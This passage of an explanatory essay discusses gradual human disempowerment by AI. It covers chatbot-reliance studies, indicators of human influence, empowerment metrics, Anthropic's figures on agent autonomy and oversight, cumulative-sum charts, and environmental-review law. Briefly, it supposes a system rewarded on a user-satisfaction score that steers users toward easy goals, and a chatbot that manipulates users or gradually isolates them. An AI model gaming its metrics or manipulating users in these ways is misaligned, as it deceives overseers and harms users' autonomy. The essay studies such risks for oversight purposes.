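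In this trial, which Li and colleagues cite, heavier users ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on the chatbot more, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start. They may already have been struggling, however. Differences between the nine groups were small and hard to interpret, partly because the voice chatbots led people to talk for longer. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one for a month is better or worse than not using one.

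In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer but without an experiment. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users at the start tended to still be heavy users at the end, and those who were tended to spend less time with other people and have lower well-being. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. The researchers measured later chatbot use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out.

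Repeated use may change how people see an AI assistant more than the assistant's memory of them does. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with an AI on five consecutive days. Some used an assistant that remembered their earlier conversations, some used one that had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest used one with no personal information. People's views of the AI's competence and usefulness, and their sense of closeness to it, changed mainly with repeated use, so deleting an assistant's memory would probably not prevent most of these changes, at least over a week. Personal information did affect how people sought advice and what they revealed.

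The strongest evidence about existing users comes from an experiment in which people stopped using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid a randomly chosen group to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to do so for one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

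Those who stopped for two weeks became about 0.10 standard deviations less lonely relative to the other group. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Their working time, general mood and well-being did not change significantly. The effect on loneliness is small, like the effects of leaving Facebook, and participants knew which group they were in. But it suggests that a person can lose human contact through a long series of useful answers, none of which a rater would flag. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, but their usual daily time on it made no difference.

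### Choosing to be told what to do

An obvious objection is that adults are entitled to let someone else decide. Anthropic's summary emphasises that users generally ask for these answers and give up their judgment voluntarily. In one of the artificial conversations, a tired user who has not eaten by one o'clock and has a report due at five asks the AI to decide what he should do. One answer tells him to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives nearly the same advice but asks which option seems more manageable. The researchers classed the first answer as disempowering, although it is hard to see what the user would have lost by following it. The preference model scored it much higher than the second.

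Sharma and colleagues think deference disempowers people only if it leads them to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't their own or to actions that conflict with their values. They don't consider deference a loss in itself, since children defer to their parents and some adults willingly enter relationships in which another person has authority over them. They are most concerned when people defer without informed consent or safeguards. They also acknowledge that the high approval ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

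This is a reasonable answer, but Opus couldn't apply it in its ratings because a transcript usually doesn't reveal a person's values. Opus often had to treat delegation itself as the warning sign. Some of the conversations it rated moderate or severe, particularly those about actions, must have involved people who got exactly the help they wanted and never regretted it.

The objection is weaker when applied to a long series of requests. The self-torturer never agrees to be in agony, even though he accepts every turn of the dial. Similarly, someone who asks for help with one difficult message has not agreed to depend on an AI for all of them. A fairer test of consent is whether people still want the arrangement after spending some time without it.

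Zhao and colleagues' experiment was a rough version of this test. Two weeks after it ended, when everyone was free to use AI again, people who had taken the long break felt slightly more autonomous and competent than the others and said they were using AI less. For some of them, their earlier reliance may have been more habit than choice. But only 442 of the 625 participants answered this last survey, and among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly.

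Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time. A useful check would include a baseline, because people forget how they used to manage. For example, it could show a user how many messages to her family she asked the assistant to write in her first month and how many last month, and let her decide whether she is happy with the change.

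## Indicators of human influence, tried on AI companies' own figures

A chatbot could show a user how her habits have changed, but nobody keeps a comparable record for an economy or a state. Researchers who want one have to rely on indicators, which are numbers they expect to move with something they can't measure directly. Human influence can't be measured directly because it depends on what an institution would do if people wanted something else, and statistics record only what the institution did.

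### What Kulveit and colleagues want to count

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. The table lists the main ones, with ways in which each could mislead.

| Indicator | How it could change while people's influence stays the same | How people's influence could fall while it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | Rents rise, so property owners receive a larger share | A few specialists earn what millions of workers used to earn |
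| AI's share of GDP | Companies relabel ordinary software as AI | AI becomes so cheap that it does most of the work for very little money |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Managers let AI settle more matters, within limits they set and check | Directors approve whatever the AI recommends and record the decisions as their own |
| Money that AI spends unsupervised | Households let AI reorder their groceries on a fixed budget | Staff approve every payment without reading it |
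| Share of popular content made mainly by people | Novelists have AI translate their books | People write everything, but an algorithm chooses what anyone sees |
| Number and depth of relationships with AI | Lonely people gain a companion and keep their friends and opinions | People take moral guidance from an assistant they feel no attachment to |
| Complexity of legislation | Parliament adds worked examples to a law to make it easier to follow | A one-sentence law tells officials to follow the system's decisions |
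| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Courts use AI to transcribe hearings | One system starts choosing which appeals a judge sees |
| How well democratic mechanisms work, for instance how often policy matches public opinion | Voters come round to what the government was going to do anyway | AI shapes public opinion, so policy goes on matching it |

Few of these indicators have a current value. The main exception is labour's share of GDP, at around 60% in the United States. The nearest figure for relationships with AI is the rate of severe attachment to Claude, 1 in 1,200, which covers one chatbot in one week. National accounts have no separate line for AI, so its share of GDP is counted within the figures for software, electricity and company profits.

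Even an accurate figure for AI's share of GDP would understate AI's role, because GDP counts what people pay for things. Suppose the forty caseworkers in the benefits office cost £1.6 million a year, and the system that replaces them costs £40,000. The system now makes every decision, but it adds only a fortieth as much to GDP as the caseworkers did. Competition between AI suppliers would reduce that contribution further. AI's share of GDP might therefore hardly change in the industries where people had handed over the most decisions.

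The last row of the table is the closest to human influence itself and the hardest to measure. A government that always does what most voters want may be obeying them, persuading them, or agreeing with them by chance. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find cases where voters changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the government, then check whether policy followed. Such cases are rare, and each requires an argument that the government didn't cause the change.

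Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how a change in one system affects the others, such as by measuring how much AI takes part in lobbying and financial regulation, through which economic power turns into political power. They want tests of whether AI models can move people emotionally or invent new ideologies, since most existing tests concern science and mathematics. But they don't say what level of any indicator should cause alarm, and they list finding such thresholds as an open research question. They point out that many of these systems have no external standard to compare with.

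Methods for detecting the aggregate effects of many separate uses of AI are still lacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting may leave people unprotected. Imperfect indicators are still useful, as long as people investigate when one changes and don't take a steady reading as reassurance.

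### Influence in bits

Mathematicians have tried to define influence more exactly. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single quantity that any creature would benefit from increasing. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. But counting options isn't enough, because some actions lead to the same result and some have unpredictable results.

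Their solution borrows from the theory of communication. An engineer can calculate a telephone line's capacity, the most information it can carry from one end to the other. Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as the line. A person sends a message by choosing an action, and receives it by observing what happens later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of the information that later observations contain about those actions

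Empowerment is measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A person with eight buttons that reliably produce eight different results has three bits of empowerment, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If all eight buttons produce the same result, the person has zero bits. Empowerment measures what people could do, so someone who has eight different results available but never presses a button still has three bits.

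Empowerment also counts only effects that the person can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. The patient has no empowerment over that neuron if they never perceive the result. By the same rule, a citizen whose letter changed a law had no empowerment over the law if she never found out.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals instead. They list the goals a person might have, calculate the chance that the person would reach each one by trying, and combine those chances into an effective number of reachable goals. In the version below, they square each chance before adding, which gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Two goals that are certain to be reached count as 2, while four that each depend on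 a coin toss count as 4 × (1/2)² = 1. They then take the logarithm of the total to get a figure in bits. They also account for what people know and can work out, so a right of appeal that a claimant has never heard of adds little to her power.

The two measures can disagree badly. Suppose a claimant can ask the benefits office to pay her weekly or monthly.

| What the office does | Empowerment | Effective number of reachable goals |
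|---|---|---|
| Always does as she asks | 1 bit | 2 |
| Does as she asks 89% of the time | 0.5 bits | 1.6 |
| Ignores her and tosses a coin | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Always does the opposite | 1 bit | 0 |

In the last row, her request completely determines what happens, so her empowerment is as high as it can be. But she never gets what she wants unless she learns to ask for the opposite.

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that empowerment can also mislead by counting choices that don't help people reach their goals. In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant lets the person reach any of the goals, which gives about 3.7 bits of empowerment. Another blocks all four goals but lets the person flip seven irrelevant switches, which gives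 9 bits. A benefits website would score well for the same reason if it let claimants change the colours, the font and the order of the menus, but never the decision.

Neither measure yet exists for a society. Both depend on what would follow from actions nobody has taken. Researchers can calculate this for a simulated world because they wrote its rules, but no one has such rules for a country. Heitzig and Potham designed their measure as an objective for a future AI system, which would use its own model of the world to increase human power, and they assume this model is decent. Someone must also choose the list of goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a different list gives a different number.

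Measuring a group's empowerment is harder still. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the definition for one agent does not extend directly to several who affect one another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite an experiment in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of simulated environments. Adding up individuals' empowerment can also miss a group's loss of power. A single voter among ten million has almost no empowerment over who governs, yet the ten million together can replace the government. If AI took over the government's work and made elections meaningless, the sum of the voters' individual empowerment would barely change, because it was already close to zero.

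For a single service, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a more modest measure that an operator could calculate from its logs, using how often users get what they want and how often they would get it by chance. Suppose users have four equally common goals and each outcome satisfies one of them, so chance alone would satisfy 25% of users. If 90% get what they want, the outcomes carry at least 1.37 bits of information about what users wanted, out of a possible 2. This minimum falls to 0.21 bits if 50% do, and to zero at 25%, the rate expected by chance. The operator should still check that users are doing better than chance, because a service that satisfied them less often than chance would also score above zero. The operator would also need to know what each user wanted, which may be easy for a benefits claim but is hard for a conversation about a marriage.

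### Work, decisions and the way back

AI companies are a good place to test indicators of human influence because they use AI agents more heavily than almost anyone else and have begun to publish figures on that use. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which cover three things that people often confuse: how much of the work AI does, how many of the decisions it makes, and whether people could take the work back.

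AI's share of the work is already very high. Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code, according to The Next Web, and the share for September was over 90%, according to an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae.

Engineers may still write more than a tenth as much code as they used to, because total output has grown. The same filing put the code contributed per engineer per day at over 45 times the 2024 level. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500, of which Claude writes 95%. The remaining 225 lines are more than twice what the engineer used to contribute. Real engineers may write much less than that, since many now mostly direct and review, but Claude's share of the code can't show whether they do, because it would have risen sharply even if they still wrote as much as before.

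Lines of code also differ in value. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued in a blog post that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. A reader commenting on another post on the same blog objected to the idea of a "fraction of work done by AIs", because having AI changes which work a company does. If Claude writes a thousand small test programs that nobody would have written by hand, its share of the work rises even though it hasn't taken over any work from people.

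The evidence on decisions is more mixed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better. Work per instruction is therefore a poor measure of lost influence, because by that measure the experts would be the most disempowered, when they were probably the best able to say what they wanted and to notice if they didn't get it.

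The division between deciding what to do and deciding how to do it can also shift without anyone choosing to change it. A programmer who asks for "a faster search page" has decided what to do, but Claude may then decide which results to drop, which users would care about. In the benefits office, the director still set the policy at step 12, and the system decided only how to apply it.

Research involves more decisions about direction than routine programming does. The Next Web also describes an internal experiment at Anthropic that took moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than the researcher had. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The experimenters chose the moments for their difficulty, so the result doesn't show how Claude would do over a whole project. But it shows why a company might start to hand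 over choices of direction as well, and why each handover would look like an improvement.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of work Claude leads is a closer indicator of who makes decisions than the share it writes, but it is still unclear how much influence the researchers lost. A scientist who lets Claude run forty minor experiments so that she can think about the one that matters no longer leads most of her projects, but she may have more say over the results than before.

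Anthropic has also measured how closely people watch its agents. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before many actions, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people do this more as they gain experience, in roughly 20% of sessions for new users and over 40% for experienced users. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work also grew, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January.

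Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so this doesn't look like a plain case of people giving up control. They seem to have stopped approving each action and started watching for trouble instead. This may be better supervision, since people who must click "yes" a hundred times soon stop reading. But the figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Also, people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they could count as experienced.

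None of these figures measures whether people could take the work back, which is the third indicator. The table applies all three indicators to two imaginary teams of programmers.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 90% | 90% |
| Share of design decisions that people make | 70% | 70% |
| Time to fix a serious fault without AI | 2 days | 5 weeks |

If a company published only the first two rows, the teams would look identical. But if the AI supplier raised its prices or shipped a faulty version, only Team A could refuse. Team B may not know that it can't refuse, because it has had no reason to try.

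A withdrawal test like the one in the Polish hospitals would fill in the missing row. Anthropic could switch Claude off for a few randomly chosen teams for a week and see which tasks they completed. That would slow the company's work while it competes with rivals, and the results from a single week would mostly reflect people's annoyance at losing the tool. A less disruptive version would give each team one old, solved fault a month to diagnose without AI, and record how long it took. The trend over two years would matter more than any single result.

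Engineers can do without some old skills as long as they can still check the result. The monthly exercise should therefore include some faults that one AI system introduced and another approved.

### Adding up small changes

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is easy to notice, but gradual disempowerment would more often involve changes too small to distinguish from an indicator's normal fluctuations. Factories have the same problem when a machine slowly drifts out of adjustment, and in 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum chart to solve it.

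The usual alternative is a chart that raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from its normal average. (The standard deviation measures how much readings usually vary.) This chart tests each reading separately, so if every reading is slightly too high, the small deviations don't add up to an alarm.

A cumulative-sum chart adds the small accidents together. After each reading, the user calculates

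S = max(0, previous S + reading − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. The reading is the number of standard deviations above the normal average. The allowance k stops harmless variation from piling up, and the zero stops a good spell from building up credit that would hide a later bad one. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

Suppose the benefits office had recorded the percentage of reviews that left the original decision unchanged. A rise could mean that claimants' objections had less effect. The table shows ten invented monthly values after an early step.

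| Month | Reading | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.8 |

The chart raises the alarm in month 10. No reading came near three standard deviations, so the other chart would have stayed silent.

Those readings averaged about one standard deviation too high. The difference between the charts is greater for a lasting shift of only half a standard deviation. The three-sigma chart then signals only when a reading is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the new average or 3.5 below it. The chance of that is about 0.64% per reading, so the chart takes about 155 readings on average to signal, while the cumulative sum takes about 38. With monthly readings, those waits are nearly 13 years and just over three years. The benefits office completed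 all twelve steps in eight years.

The cumulative sum also gives fewer false alarms. When nothing has changed, a pair of cumulative sums (one for rises, one for falls) gives a false alarm about once in 465 readings, compared with about once in 370 for the three-sigma chart. Other settings would detect a shift of 0.5 even sooner. An allowance of 0.5 exactly cancels that shift, so S reaches the limit only through random variation. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, false alarms would be about as frequent as on the three-sigma chart, and the wait would fall to about 29 readings.

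All of this depends on the baseline the user chooses. Suppose each of the office's twelve steps raises the indicator by half a standard deviation, and the steps are eight months apart. If the office always measures from the average it recorded before step 1, the readings will be one standard deviation above that average after step 2 and one and a half above it after step 3. The alarm will typically sound within about a year and a half, when the office has taken two or three of its twelve steps.

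Now suppose the office treats the new average as normal as soon as each step is complete and resets S to zero, on the grounds that the procedure has changed and the old figures no longer describe it. The readings then vary around zero again after every step, and the allowance pulls S back down. Over the eight years, the indicator moves six standard deviations from where it started, yet the chance of an alarm is only a few per cent, and any alarm would be false.

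An office that wants to keep its chart up to date can run two charts. One uses the latest normal level, to catch sudden faults in the current system. The other keeps the original level until somebody outside the office agrees to change it.

This method is harder to apply to social statistics than to factory measurements. The waiting times above assume that each reading is independent of the last, but if one month's backlog affects the next month's decisions, a single chance event could cause a run of high readings. This would produce more false alarms, so the office would have to raise h. The office would also need a stable period before step 1 to learn how much the indicator normally varies, and many organisations have already missed that period. Many national economic figures come out every three months, and at that rate 38 readings take nine and a half years.

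An alarm also doesn't identify its cause. Reviews might leave decisions unchanged more often because the system ignores objections, or because it makes fewer mistakes for claimants to object to. To find out which, someone would have to decide a sample of the rejected objections again by hand, which is possible only while the office still employs someone able to do it.

### Who keeps the figures

The companies have most of the data. National statistics offices can measure wages and spending, but only Anthropic can see how often its customers let Claude act without asking. The companies can also change how they collect the data. Anthropic's June 2026 *Economic Index* report sampled data at a higher rate than earlier editions and introduced a new program for classifying what each conversation produced, because chat transcripts no longer captured how people were using AI. These changes were sensible,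 but a reader who compares the new figures with the old ones may mistake a change in method for a change in people's behaviour, or the reverse.

Each new method resets the baseline, which is a version of the benefits office's mistake. The usual remedy is to run the old and new methods together for a while and publish both results, so that others can connect the two series. Where the old method no longer makes sense, the company could keep a sample of old data and apply every new classifier to it, for as long as it is allowed to store those conversations.

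The figures also depend heavily on which product a company counts. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic classed just over half of conversations on its chat website as augmentation, in which people learn, get feedback or refine a piece of work with Claude. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, nearly eight in ten interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. A company could quote the first figure to look like a maker of helpful tools, or the second to impress investors with its savings on labour.

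Outside evaluators can check such figures if companies give them access. The non-profit METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research. It found that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in the autumn. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from rival developers. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and to list what was missing.

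That is better than a company assessing itself, and Anthropic's reason may well be genuine. But the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Several evaluators would be better than one, because readers could see whether they disagreed. Letting the evaluators choose what to measure would help more, since Anthropic chose the three measures it currently proposes: AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power.

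Publication also changes how people behave. The 26% figure soon became a headline, in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Press coverage gives a company reasons to care how its figures look, and a law that attached consequences to them would give it more. Suppose a regulator let AI lead no more than 30% of a company's research. The company could comply by telling a researcher to sign each of Claude's plans. The reported share would fall, but the researchers' influence would stay the same or even shrink slightly, because signing would leave them less time to read.

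An indicator tends to stop working once people have a reason to move it, which economists call Goodhart's law. AI companies already face this problem in their discussions about slowing down. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits partly based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own loss curve, but warned that pretraining loss, though an excellent research tool, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that it doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable by putting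 its effort into that stage.

AI systems can exploit an indicator too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say their measure of how often users get what they want should be used only for monitoring, never as a training signal. A system rewarded for a high score might learn to steer users towards goals that are easy to satisfy, which would raise the score and might even please the users.

Some indicators are harder to game than others. A team can easily add a signature to a plan, but a team that can't find a fault without AI can't easily pretend that it can, particularly if an outside examiner picks the fault and the day. Such tests take more work than counting lines of code, so an organisation could check the simpler indicators every month and run a test when one of them suggests a problem, plus a few times at random in case the simpler indicators have stopped working. The examiner would need the right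 to run tests without the organisation's consent, because the teams with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree to them.

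## Laws that make decision-makers count earlier steps

An examiner who finds that an office can no longer manage without AI would want a rule that had stopped the handovers sooner. A limit on the size of each step would not have done it. Suppose a ministry allows any step that removes no more than 2% of the decisions people still make. After 60 such steps, the share they still make is:

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30

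People have lost 70% of their decisions without any step breaking the rule. The ministry could pick a stricter figure, but it doesn't know how many steps are coming. A limit of 1.15% per step would leave people with half their decisions after 60 steps and a quarter after 120.

A limit on the total loss applies however many steps it takes. If people must keep at least 80% of the decisions they made at the start, and each step removes 2% of those they still make, the office can take eleven steps but not a twelfth. To enforce the limit, someone has to know how much the earlier steps removed. American officials have had to keep this kind of count for environmental effects since the 1970s, and they have often done it badly.

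### A little sediment at a time

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they build, fund or approve them. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency writes a full environmental impact statement. If it isn't sure, it can start with a shorter assessment.

In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations against comparing each project only with the landscape just before it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines a project's cumulative impact to include its effect when added to past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever undertakes them. Such an impact can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

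Under this definition, an agency couldn't ignore damage just because a private company or another department had caused most of it. The regulations also listed ten factors for judging whether effects were significant. *Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures* (Martin and Perls, 2025) explains that one factor was whether the action might set a precedent for later actions with significant effects. The benefits office would have done well to ask this at step 6, when the system began approving the simplest claims, because step 7 let the system refuse some.

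The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, had to apply the rule when it planned several timber sales in one Oregon watershed. In its assessments of two sales, the Bureau wrote little about the combined effects of the logging. A federal appeals court found the assessments inadequate in *Klamath-Siskiyou Wildlands Center v. Bureau of Land Management* (2004). The judges explained that a little sediment in a creek may not harm salmon, but small amounts from several places can add up until a little more leaves no salmon alive. They said the Bureau needed to add up the acres to be logged, but that the total didn't show how the logging would affect the creek.

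That failure was common. In 1995, McCold and Holman reviewed 89 of the shorter assessments and found that only 35 mentioned cumulative impacts. Nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. A ministry that told its offices to "consider the cumulative effects of AI" would probably get similar paragraphs unless it also told them what to count.

The rule also didn't guarantee a fixed baseline. In 2005 the Council advised agencies that they could usually describe the combined effect of past actions by describing the current environment, without going through the history. This saves a lot of work, but it makes it easy to treat a creek's current salmon population as the baseline even when half the salmon are already gone. Pauly saw fisheries scientists make the same mistake.

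### The rule's withdrawal

The first Trump administration repealed the definition in 2020 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The Biden administration restored the duty in 2022. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order under which the Council had issued its regulations, and the Council removed all of them that April.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final on 8 January 2026. The Council received about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters, and changed nothing in response. It reasoned that without the executive order it had no authority to bind other agencies, so it had to remove the regulations whatever the consequences. The duty to count earlier steps had lasted for more than four decades, with one interruption, but it had always depended on an order that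 any president could revoke.

Meanwhile, the Supreme Court had narrowed what the Act itself requires. The case concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new lines, had written an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages, according to the opinion reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. An appeals court found the statement inadequate because it did not properly consider the extra drilling in the basin or refining on the Gulf Coast.

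The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in May 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). It held that the Board had to study only the railway, and that courts should give agencies substantial deference. It said a modest project should not become a "scapegoat" for everything that follows from it. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) accepts that courts may be reluctant to impose huge liability for a minor action. But an environmental statement imposes no liability and only provides information about where a step might lead to the person about to approve it.

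The Court also assumed that other agencies would examine the drilling and refining when those projects came up. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, point out that the Court gave no evidence for this, and that more projects may soon be exempt from review. They also think the decision blurs the line between two separate projects and one project that an agency has split up to make its effects look small.

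Justice Sotomayor, with two colleagues, reached the same result for a narrower reason. The Board had no authority to reject a railway because of harms from what its trains would carry, so it didn't need to study those harms. This seems a more sensible limit. A benefits office can't control what the tax office does with AI, but it can refuse its own next step, and it should know about the eleven steps that came before it.

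Since then, the Council has discouraged agencies from counting earlier steps. Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026) describes guidance from September 2025 under which agencies need to consider only the "proposed action at hand". Martin and Perls analyse an earlier draft template that leaves out the old ban on dividing projects into parts. The template encourages agencies to set a monetary threshold below which they presume a project is not major, which limits each step but not the total. It also excludes effects that would occur regardless of the project. This is close to the no-difference argument, which an agency could make for any one of a thousand small projects.

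Some of the duty survives, because the Act is still law and the Supreme Court said in 1976 that agencies must consider proposals together when they are pending at the same time and their effects would combine. That ruling would not help with steps proposed one after another. California has its own environmental review law, and the state's transport department, Caltrans, still has its *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* online for reviews under that law.

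### One project in several pieces

Courts have been firmer when someone divides a single plan to avoid scrutiny. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the US Forest Service had assessed a new logging road in Idaho without assessing the logging. The appeals court ordered it to consider both together, because the agency would not have built the road without the timber sales and could not have held the sales without the road.

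The European Court of Justice has made similar rulings. Ireland used to require an environmental assessment for peat extraction only if the site covered at least 50 hectares. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the Court ruled that a size limit alone was unlawful, because every project of a certain kind could then escape assessment even if together they did serious damage. In 2009, the Court considered a power line between Italy and Austria. Lines of its type needed an assessment if they were longer than 15 kilometres, and only about 7 kilometres lay in Austria. The Court ruled that Austria had to count the whole line, including the part that Italy would approve.

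American highway officials have decided whether a stretch of road is a complete project or part of a larger one by asking whether it has "independent utility". A stretch passes this test if it would be worth building even if nobody ever extended it.

Every step in the benefits office would pass too. Drafting letters by AI was worthwhile whether or not the system ever decided a claim, and nobody had a twelve-step plan to conceal. A ban on splitting therefore covers a ministry that has already decided to automate the whole office and seeks approval for one task at a time, but not a ministry that keeps finding good reasons for another step. The second is the more likely route to gradual disempowerment. To address it, officials need to consider the combined effect of separate projects, as in the *Ireland* ruling.

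Merger law faces the same problem when a company grows by buying many rivals, each too small to worry a regulator. Under the EU's merger regulation, deals between the same buyer and seller within two years count as one. Under the broader US merger guidelines of 2023, regulators may examine a whole series of acquisitions. That year the Federal Trade Commission sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners, accusing it of buying more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas to dominate the market and raise prices.

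A two-year window would be too short for the benefits office, whose steps were spread over eight years. Both merger rules also count only a single buyer's acquisitions, so a similar rule would miss the combined effect of a thousand accountancy firms that each stop training juniors.

### The cost of counting

The usual objection to these reviews is that they take too long. The White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026) presents the repeal as permitting reform. The Utah railway won approval in December 2021, but construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled three and a half years later. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen* attributes a 17-year delay at an Alaskan gold mine to environmental reviews and litigation. Its writers are lawyers who have represented mining interests, but Kranz and Perls say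 that supporters of environmentally useful projects are also frustrated with the reviews. In 2023, Congress passed page limits and deadlines for the reviews, and President Biden signed them into law.

They reply that shorter reviews may not speed projects up. People who can't comment on a project before its approval may sue afterwards, and a less thorough review gives them more grounds to sue. The Council called similar warnings speculative. The new procedures are too recent for either side to point to results.

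A better reply is that decision-makers can count earlier steps without a new 3,600-page report for each one. The Clean Air Act uses a simpler method in places where the air is cleaner than the national standard. Regulators fix a baseline when the first large polluter applies for a permit, and the law limits how far pollution may rise above it. In most of these areas, the annual average for particles up to 10 micrometres wide can rise by at most 17 micrograms per cubic metre. If three factories have together added 15, a fourth can add only 2, even if it is the cleanest of the four.

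This favors early builders over latecomers. But the fourth factory can't argue that its contribution is small, and nobody has to study the first three to find out how much room is left. A ministry could keep a similar count of the caseworkers who can decide a claim unaided. While the number was well above a set minimum, a new use of AI would need only a quick check. The ministry could save slow, expensive reviews for steps that would bring the number close to that minimum.

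If an auditor had held up step 6 for a year, however, thousands of people with simple claims would have waited longer for their money. That is a reason to set the limit carefully and to let the office keep the steps that save claimants the most time.

### What European AI rules add up

The EU's rules for AI and online platforms impose duties before anyone has proved harm, unlike a damages award such as K.G.M.'s. A few of the rules refer to effects that build up.

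The AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble includes harms "that may be accumulated over time", so a chatbot that gradually isolated a user from her family might break the law even if no single conversation did much damage. But the ban doesn't cover gradual harm without manipulation, so it wouldn't apply to the system in the benefits office, which deceived nobody.

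The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover AI that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, but they generally exempt a system that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a decision that a person will make, unless it profiles people. The AI would probably be exempt in steps 1 to 3, when it drafted letters, summarised files and chased missing papers. It would not be exempt in later steps, and the ministry would then have to provide human oversight and assess the effect on people's rights.

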